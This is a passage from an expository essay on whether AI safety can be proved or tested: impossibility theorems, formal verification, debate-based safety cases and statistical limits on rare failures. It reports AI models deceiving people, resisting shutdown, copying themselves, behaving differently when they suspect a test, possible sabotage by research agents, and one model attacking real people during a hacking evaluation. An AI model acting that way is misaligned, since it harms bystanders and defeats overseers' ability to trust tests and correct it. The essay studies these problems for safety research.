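Power matters because an AI can't act on a bad motive without an opportunity. Carlsmith criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that takeover would be so easy for an AI that the slightest wish for power would make it try. He hopes that developers can restrict the options of moderately capable AIs, so that an AI would lose something if its attempt failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI not far beyond human ability could cause a catastrophe. The simulated network attack that two models completed in 2026 shows that an AI's options can grow within a year, though it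 doesn't show that either model could take over anything. A developer who judged a model aligned enough when it could do little harm would have to judge it again after it gained new skills or access.

To correct her assistant, the woman with the packed suitcase needs only to be able to switch it off. But Carlsmith reports that models have deceived people, resisted being shut down and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, which weakens any plan that relies on correcting mistakes later. Speed could also weaken such a plan, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution works only if people can react before the system has changed too much. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. Developers who revise a model's goals once a year would then be revising them after as much change as used to take up to five years.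 They would depend less on later correction if they could verify an AI's goals before deploying it, but theorems limit what any general method of verification can do.

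## What impossibility theorems and proofs of safety show

No method can tell, for every possible computer program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Many arguments that nobody can build a provably safe AI start from this theorem. They usually use "safe" in its strictest sense, to mean never failing on any input, so a single failure is enough to show that a system isn't safe.

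### Why no checker works for every program

Suppose a company wants a checker that can always determine correctly whether a program will ever delete the company's files. If a programmer takes a program that searches for the solution to a puzzle and adds an instruction at the end to delete everything, the new program will delete the files if and only if the search ends. A perfect checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which would make the result of the check wrong.

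Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't apply to properties of the program's text. A checker can easily detect an instruction to delete files, but it can't always determine whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether to run them. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but the conjecture was still unproven when the paper appeared in November 2026. To certify the program as safe, the gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture.

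Running an unsafe program can show that it is unsafe, because at some point it opens the safe. For other rules, observation can't always confirm even a violation. Suppose the assistant has to answer every customer eventually. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, so nobody can be sure that the assistant has broken the rule.

The gatekeeper can still avoid running unsafe programs by admitting only those that have no instruction to open the safe, or that come with a proof of safety it can check. It will turn away some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable set of rules excludes at least one harmless program about as long as the rules themselves. Rice's theorem therefore makes a careful gatekeeper less useful, but not less safe. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to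 defeat the checker, not from typical ones.

### Designed systems and trained ones

A developer has to check only its own program, not every possible one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that developers should build guarantees in from the start instead of trying to align an arbitrary AI afterwards.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts this in principle but doubts that developers will do it. Based on attendance at AI conferences, it estimates at most a 9% chance that the makers of the first general AI will design it for safety from the ground up. Conference attendance is a poor guide to how one company will build one system, but the way developers make AI models today is a better reason for doubt. A programmer who writes a calculator knows what each line is for, whereas an automatic training process sets the billions of numbers in a neural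 network.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can run for any length of time. A typical language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so a checker could in principle try every input up to a given length. An agent that works for weeks and keeps notes is closer to the programs the theorem covers. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs almost as long as the limit.

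*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that people can check a general AI at one moment, but that no algorithm can guarantee that the result will still hold after every change the AI makes to itself. A second AI can't take over supervision, because it would need a supervisor too. A developer could require a new check after every change, before the AI runs again. This wouldn't provide a permanent certificate, and it works only if the AI can't change itself without permission.

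### A target with no volume

*The Alignment Trap* counts a system as perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any input. One of its theorems treats each setting of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The paper claims that the perfectly safe settings have zero volume in this space, just as an infinitely thin line on a floor has zero area. A dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting the line, and the paper concludes that training will almost surely miss the safe settings too.

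The proof of zero volume has a gap. In the proof, a safe system must have some minimum safety margin, and an arbitrarily small change in the parameters is supposed to be able to push the margin below that minimum. This is true only of a system exactly at the minimum. If a robot has to stay one metre away from people and actually stays three metres away, a small enough change will still leave it at least 2.9 metres away, which is safe. All parameter settings close enough to the robot's current one are therefore safe too, so the set of safe settings has more than zero volume.

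The paper's own experiment is also evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. The paper cites this as evidence that safe policies are rare, but it also claims to prove that the safe set has zero volume even when some error is acceptable. If that were true, a random sample should have contained no such policies. The proof mistakenly treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true.

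A third calculation depends on the assumption that only one behaviour is safe. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible situations and 65,536 ways of answering yes or no to them, so the safe fraction is one in 65,536. But if only one of the 16 situations is dangerous, and "no" is the safe answer there, half of those ways are safe.

Even a correct proof of zero volume wouldn't show that training fails. A marble in a round bowl rolls towards the lowest point wherever it starts, although that point has no area. Training likewise moves a network downhill on a measure of its errors, so its success depends on whether the slope leads towards safe behaviour. *The Alignment Trap* assumes, as an axiom, that training paths miss sets with zero volume. That may be reasonable for training unrelated to safety, but not for training that aims at it.

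Engineers can also deliberately put a system in a set of zero volume. For example, a company that disconnects a chatbot from the company's bank account sets the chatbot's spending to exactly zero, even though a number picked at random between 0 and 100 has no chance of being exactly zero.

### The cost of checking every case

The central point of the paper's other main theorem, which is about verification, is correct. Suppose an AI's behaviour depends on a number of yes-or-no facts, and it has to be safe for every combination of them. With 30 facts there are about a billion combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to check this way.

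*The Alignment Trap* shows why nobody should count on finding a cleverer method that always avoids trying them all. Its proof turns any logical formula into an AI that is safe exactly when the formula is true in every case. A fast checker for perfect safety could therefore also check formulas quickly, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Computer scientists call such problems coNP-complete. A single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but confirming a "yes" may take impossibly long.

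According to the paper, the problem stays this hard even if some error is acceptable, but the theorem covers only tolerances too small to allow even one failing combination. With 300 facts, that means less than one failure in 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. At the one-in-a-billion failure rate that the paper predicts society will demand, the theorem applies only to systems with 29 facts or fewer, and a computer can check all 537 million combinations of 29 facts. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't show that a rate of one in a billion is too hard to verify.

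Worst-case results may also have little bearing on ordinary cases. Sudoku is very hard in general if the grid can be any size, yet people regularly solve the ones in newspapers. The paper replies that capable AI systems will look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail, and that a single failure could be fatal. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input a system might receive, but the theorem is about the worst system a checker might have to examine. Developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check.

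A more modest result in the same paper should worry developers who rely on testing alone. For any finite list of tests, there is a system that passes them all and then fails on an input not on the list. A developer therefore needs some reason beyond the test results to think its own system isn't like that.

### An AI that is never wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, instead call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once.

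Their proof uses a program, G, that queries the AI about whether G always stops. If the AI answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately. A safe AI can't answer yes, because that answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but the AI can never say so. This version assumes that the AI always finishes answering, but the full proof doesn't.

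The result doesn't rule out safe AI. An AI that answers "don't know" to everything is safe by this definition, and one that gives that answer only to puzzles like G could still be very useful. It could even explain that G stops if the AI never makes false claims, since that explanation doesn't count as the "yes" that makes G run forever. Retraining the AI to recognise G wouldn't remove the problem, because someone could write a new G about the retrained version.

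This definition also leaves out most of what people want from safety, since an AI that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making nerve gas hasn't made a false claim. Panigrahy and Sharan have since renamed the property "accuracy", in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026). The theorem sounds much less alarming under that name, because few people will be shocked that a system that is never wrong has to leave some questions unanswered.

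Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a looser requirement than never being wrong. The AI may answer partly at random, as long as the rate at which it says a program stops is within 25 percentage points of the rate at which the program does stop. They prove that if such an AI always finishes answering, some program stops at least 99% of the time, yet the AI can only say "don't know" about it. A theorem of this kind can therefore still hold when an approximate standard replaces an exact one.

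### Agreement to within a margin

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts with an approximate standard. Nayebi treats alignment as getting people and AI systems to agree. Each party estimates how well something meets an objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. They agree if the probability that their estimates differ by at most ε (epsilon) is greater than 1 − δ (delta).

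ε is the largest disagreement they will accept, and δ is how often they will accept a larger one. Suppose a doctor and an AI are judging summaries of medical records, with ε set at 0.05 and δ at 0.01. If the doctor expects a summary to score 0.80, the AI's estimate should be between 0.75 and 0.85, and their estimates must be this close in more than 99% of cases. Setting both ε and δ to zero would require exact agreement every time.

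Nayebi gives procedures that reach approximate agreement, so the goal is achievable, but it can be expensive. In the revised version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that in the hardest cases the parties must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε),

where M is the number of objectives and N the number of parties. Here is how this minimum changes with each of them:

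| | Objectives | Parties | ε | Minimum communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Smaller margin | 10 | 2 | 0.001 | 3 |
| More objectives | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| More parties | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 |

A margin 100 times smaller only triples the minimum, while 100 times as many objectives multiply it by 100. The minimum grows without bound as ε approaches zero, but long before then the number of objectives and parties can matter more than precision. Because loosening ε can't make up for trying to agree about everything people value, Nayebi recommends that people settle on a short list of priorities.

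A further cost comes from the number of situations the parties have to consider, which Nayebi calls D. An objective that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible situations. For a broad class of methods, in which each message changes the parties' beliefs only gradually, the minimum becomes proportional to

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν (nu) measures how far apart their beliefs are at the start. If D is a billion and ν is 0.1, the first term in the brackets is 100 million. Loosening ε from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the second term from about 10 to about 3, which makes practically no difference to the total.

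Nayebi also concludes that AI systems with limited training data will miss some rare situations in which mistakes are very harmful. An AI can score well in training and still fail badly in those situations. The remedy is to concentrate on the dangerous situations instead of covering all situations equally.

These results assume perfectly rational parties who communicate honestly, and Nayebi argues that real settings can only be harder. That is right if the real setting has the same objectives and starting beliefs. But the minimums apply to objectives and beliefs chosen to make agreement difficult, and real ones often have patterns that make it easier. A doctor and an AI who both think that a summary should mention allergies don't need to discuss every possible patient. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, because both could overlook the same dangerous drug interaction.

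### What a proof of safety covers

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from proving properties of particular programs. In 2009, for example, an Australian team proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. Software checked every step of the proof, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, proposed something similar for AI. The proposal needs a model of how the AI's actions affect the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that the AI will meet the specification in the model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

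Suppose the makers of an insulin pump prove that its software will never deliver more than ten units in an hour. The proof may be flawless, but it assumes that the valve releases exactly the amount the software orders. If the valve leaks, the patient can still get too much. The specification may also be wrong, because eight units could be dangerous for a patient who has skipped lunch. If the model of the valve and the specification are both right, the proof makes it certain that the software is safe. To support those two assumptions, the makers need tests of the valve and medical evidence about patients, which can be stronger or weaker.

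The same thing happens with real software. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington examined three systems that coordinate networked computers and that their makers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about things such as the surrounding software, but none in the protocols that were central to the proofs. Such proofs can therefore be very valuable, partly because they show people where to look for the remaining bugs.

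A model can also leave out a whole route to harm. In 2018, researchers revealed that attackers could extract secrets from common computer chips by measuring how long certain operations took. A proof that a program never prints a password doesn't show that the password is safe if an attacker can work it out from such delays. Pérez-Acle's definition of confidentiality likewise covers only what a program publishes, not its timing.

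For an AI model that talks to people, the specification may be the hardest part of a safety proof. An insulin pump has a maximum dose, but *The Alignment Trap* points out that nobody has a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans". Developers can still prove narrower claims. They might prove that the software around an agent lets it send messages only through a channel that people monitor. If the hardware works as assumed, that guarantee would hold whatever the agent tried to do.

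### Errors that shrink with training

Training can also come with a guarantee that holds only in the limit. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and Pfau of the UK government's AI Security Institute and their colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for research and worries that the agent might sabotage the results. The company would have two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge would pick the winner. If honest answers win whenever both debaters do their best, training should make the agent more honest.

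Buhl and colleagues call this an "asymptotic guarantee". As training continues, the debaters should approach a point at which neither could do better by changing its strategy, and near that point the agent would make few mistakes. But the company has to stop training at some point and use the agent. The agent's error rate could then be 0.1% or 40%, even if further training would bring it towards zero. The company therefore needs an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues call this limit ε, but it is different from Nayebi's ε. They warn that training might take a very long time to get close enough.

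An asymptotic guarantee is a mathematical version of the limit view and, like Sweden's goal of zero road deaths, gives only a direction.

The sketch has the company keep training the agent during use. If the debates always rewarded the right answers, the total damage compared with a fully aligned agent would be at most proportional to

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ (rho) is the most damage one decision can do, k is the number of decisions between rounds of training and T is the total number of decisions. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, the limit on total damage becomes ten times as large, but the limit on average damage per decision becomes ten times as small. The average approaches zero even though the total may keep growing.

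Real debates will sometimes reward wrong answers. If they leave the agent wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the limit on total damage has a second part, proportional to ρ × ε′ × T. This part adds a constant amount to the limit on average damage, so that limit no longer approaches zero as T grows.

If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be so large that these limits would provide no reassurance. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings in which serious harm takes many bad actions. Their agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours. It then sends back a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

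A low average error rate may still allow sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. An agent that behaves perfectly in 19 runs and takes 20 bad actions in the next averages only one bad action per run, but it can commit sabotage in the twentieth. The company therefore needs a limit that holds within each run. As Buhl and colleagues point out, it also has to stop the agent from coordinating its bad actions across runs.

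As with the insulin pump, part of the argument lies outside the proof. A complete debate would go through every argument and counterargument, which would take far too long, so the debaters follow only one line of argument. The sketch calls for a proof that the short debate gives nearly the same answers as the complete one. Such a proof wouldn't show that the complete debate reaches the truth, because the judges might share a bias, or a debater might use a word in different senses at different steps.

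The company would also have to show that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show this reliably, and they say their argument isn't strong with current techniques.

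## How low a risk the evidence can support

Without a proof, a developer has to judge a model by tests. If the model handles 3,000 test requests without a dangerous answer, the developer can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but can't conclude that it is zero.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, it passes any one request with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well. By convention, statisticians stop at the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

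(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np has to be about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. One failure in those trials would raise that limit to about one in 630.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a test of this size would find no failures at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95% chance of being below that limit. That chance also depends on what people knew about the model before the test.

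The table assumes that each trial takes one minute and that the developer runs one at a time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A developer can shorten these times by running many copies at once. More clean trials lower the limit, but they can't bring it to zero unless the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. For example, a model that fails once in a trillion requests would almost certainly pass a test of three million.

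### What engineers found with critical software

Two papers from 1993 made this point about the computers that control aircraft and industrial plants. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

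Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions, and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

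Aviation's target of one in a billion per hour excluded software faults. The draft guidelines for certifying aircraft software set no numerical limit on errors because nobody could reliably estimate such low rates. People who want AI to meet the aviation target are therefore asking its developers to demonstrate something that regulators didn't ask of aircraft software.

### What prior knowledge can add

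The rule of three uses only the test results, while a Bayesian analysis also uses what people believed before the test. The analyst gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, called a prior, then adjusts that probability according to how well the rate predicts the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should think that the system will last another s hours with probability

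t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before the system had an even chance of lasting a billion more. By the same calculation, after t hours without a failure, the observer can be 95% sure that the hourly failure rate is below 3/t, as in the rule of three.

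Better prior knowledge helps, but it has to supply most of the confidence. Suppose a system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours without failure, and the testers can run it for only 1,000. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who puts that chance at 45.8% before the test raises it to 50% after 1,000 hours without failure. Such a test should convince only someone who was nearly convinced already.

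A good track record seldom justifies such a strong prior. If a team's methods have met the target on all ten previous projects, and we know nothing else, the chance that they will meet it again is 11/12, or about 92%. Even that estimate holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody can measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Prior knowledge is more useful when it concerns whether a fault exists at all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful programming are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a small program is free of a certain kind of fault. The chance that such a fault ever causes a failure is then at most 10%, however often people use the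 program. By contrast, a program that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly fail within ten million.

Clean tests can strengthen this kind of belief, and they do so more when the possible fault would show up often. If the only possible fault would show up once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 clean trials raise the engineers' confidence that there is no fault from 90% to 99.5%. If it would show up once in a million uses, the same trials raise their confidence to only 90.03%.

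It is hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure that a large language model will never give a dangerous answer. Its developers therefore depend more on testing than the makers of a small control program do.

### Why clean AI tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a model's users write in a language that the tests left out, and the model fails on one in 100 of their requests. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but three million clean trials in English wouldn't reveal it.

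Even a small change in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an estimated chance of roughly one in eight million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia. For one rewording of that request, the estimate was 28%. So a tester who asks 30 questions 100 times each gets 3,000 answers but learns about only those 30 questions.

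People also search for failures on purpose. If a weakness affects one in ten million ordinary requests, three million random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and tell others. Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

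When developers update a model, its clean test record does not automatically carry over to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a system. If a developer ran three million trials without a failure before an update and 3,000 after it, the lowest risk of failure the tests can support for the new version is one in 1,000, unless the developer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

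Copies of one model can fail together, as in the ten hospitals that shared a hidden flaw. This also makes mass testing less informative than it looks. Three million trials run in one week all share that week's date and news, so they can't reveal a fault that a later event will trigger in every copy.

Adding a different system as a backup may help less than people expect. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini think this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

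Finally, the limit of 3/n holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat in its tests, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. Littlewood and Strigini had noticed a similar problem in ordinary software by 2011. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was often whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the judge of the answers.

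### When a model suspects a test

A clean test record is much weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched. Monitoring after release might catch what the tests missed, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, but suspects it is being tested in all but 120 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the limit is still one in 1,000. But if it might make a difference, only those 120 trials show what the model does when it suspects nothing, and the limit for that situation is 3/120, or one in 40. If the model kept suspecting a test equally often, the developer would need 75,000 trials without a failure to get back to one in 1,000.

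Even that is optimistic, because the 120 trials may be unusual and a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. If a model recognised every test and behaved well only during tests, no number of them would expose it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless until its release. For this reason, it wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings.

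A model can suspect a test without acting any differently. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The complaint is fair, because the effect on behaviour determines how far to discount a clean record. If the effect were known to be negligible, all 3,000 trials would count as evidence.

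Bad behaviour is still informative when a model suspects a test, even though good behaviour then reveals little. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

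### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

So many people use language models that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures.

One way is to measure how likely each request is to cause a failure. Two requests may both get a refusal in a test, even though one would get a dangerous answer once in 3,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) calls this chance the request's "elicitation probability". For a specific dangerous sentence, researchers can calculate it from the probability the model gives to each word, even if the model never produces the sentence.

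They found that the riskiest request in a set tends to get riskier in a regular way as the set grows. This invented example shows the pattern:

| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 |

The natural logarithms of these chances are about −16, −8, −4 and −2, so each tenfold increase in requests halves the logarithm. A developer who tried 1,000 requests would probably see no dangerous answer from the riskiest one, but could extend the pattern to forecast the risk with 100,000. Jones and colleagues make such forecasts by fitting a line to the ten riskiest requests in a test, using scales on which the pattern is straight.

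They tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast misuse across 90,000 requests from a sample of 900. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

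Forecasts in the main experiment were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. In a smaller experiment, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests and real ones come from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. Their forecasts therefore help make up for a test's small size, but not for its differences from real use. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests did, whereas a popular model answers billions.

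Angell and colleagues instead make failures more common and then correct for this, a technique called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and it is 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 answers from each model, about 100 of the unsafe version's would be harmful, but probably none of the original's.

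The method can estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and its estimates generally agreed with direct counts that used 10 to 20 times as many samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

This method can also give a wrong estimate without any obvious sign. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, equally often, but the unsafe version almost never fails in the second way. Most samples will then contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be half the true value. If a failure of the second kind does appear, its very large weight can make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the sampling produces plenty of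 failures.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They use the model's internal signals to identify half-finished answers that look likely to turn harmful, and keep shifting their sampling towards those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that searches among a model's internal states instead of among texts. All these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance, so they can't estimate the risk of a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

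### Showing an absence

One good poem shows that a model can write poetry, but a thousand refusals don't show that it will never help someone build a weapon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research, unlike most AI research, has to show that something is absent. It also has to limit the worst outcome rather than report average performance.

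Navaie treats these as separate requirements. A team might search hard for dangerous behaviour but report only the average result of its attacks, which could hide an attack that worked every time. Another team might study the worst case but publish only its successes.

Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect, because its possible inputs are unlimited. Navaie also rejects one in a billion as a numerical target for alignment, since researchers lack the accident records, the well-defined list of failures and the stable systems that would give the figure a clear meaning. Navaie argues instead that the evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets more severe and harder to reverse.

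That principle is sensible, but Navaie goes further and calls any catastrophic failure rate above zero presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. If "exhaustive" meant ruling out every failure, Navaie's own account of what tests can do implies that no general-purpose model could pass. The demand makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof. A developer who says that a catastrophe won't happen should have to support that claim, without critics first having to show that one has happened.

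Navaie also says that passing a test may be evidence of deception, which is true only in a narrow sense. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be safe, 5% likely to be openly misaligned and 5% likely to be misaligned but able to hide it. If the openly misaligned kind always fails the test and the others always pass, a pass raises the chance of hidden misalignment from 5% to 5.3%. But it also raises the chance that the model is safe, from 90% to 94.7%. The pass is therefore reassuring overall, although all the remaining risk comes from misalignment that the test can't detect.

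A pilot study in the same paper shows that finding no cases in a small sample proves little. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with such a check could still be as high as 27.8%. The rule of three, which is rough for such a small sample, gives 30%.

### Useful numbers and false precision

People learn more from a number than from the word "safe" when the tests resemble the actual use. Suppose a company picks 3,000 of last month's customer conversations at random, replays them with a new model and finds no leak of personal data. If it reports a leak rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, a buyer who expects 100,000 similar conversations can plan for as many as 100 leaks.

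A limit on risk needs a stated confidence level, because the same 3,000 trials support a limit of one in 650 with 99% confidence or one in 4,300 with 50%. A developer who leaves out the confidence level can pick whichever limit sounds best. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat a claim and the confidence in it as a pair. How low a figure can go depends on the system and the evidence, and they reject the idea, which others have attributed to them, that nobody can ever support a figure below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

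A risk figure is falsely precise when it is far below anything the tests could check. Angell and colleagues estimate that one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, has a five-in-a-trillion chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. Their direct counts used 10,000 samples per request, too few to distinguish that rate from one in a million. The estimate might be right, but the rate for a rewording of the request was 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. The first figure is therefore almost no guide to the risk from people who ask the same thing in their own words.

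Because of such problems, some engineers refuse to assign any probabilities to design faults. They think the numbers encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these engineers still recommend some practices over others, so they must believe those practices make accidents less likely. This is a good reply, but it is a stronger argument for reasoning with probabilities than for publishing very small ones.

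Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines for nuclear power didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. If a plant needed better protection than that, its designers had to add a separate safety system.

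## How safety claims about AI are written and what they should contain

Designers who add a separate safety system to a nuclear plant still have to persuade a regulator that the software and the extra system are good enough together. In Britain they do this in a safety case, and AI developers have begun to adopt the format.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case contains a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. Here is an invented one for such a plant:

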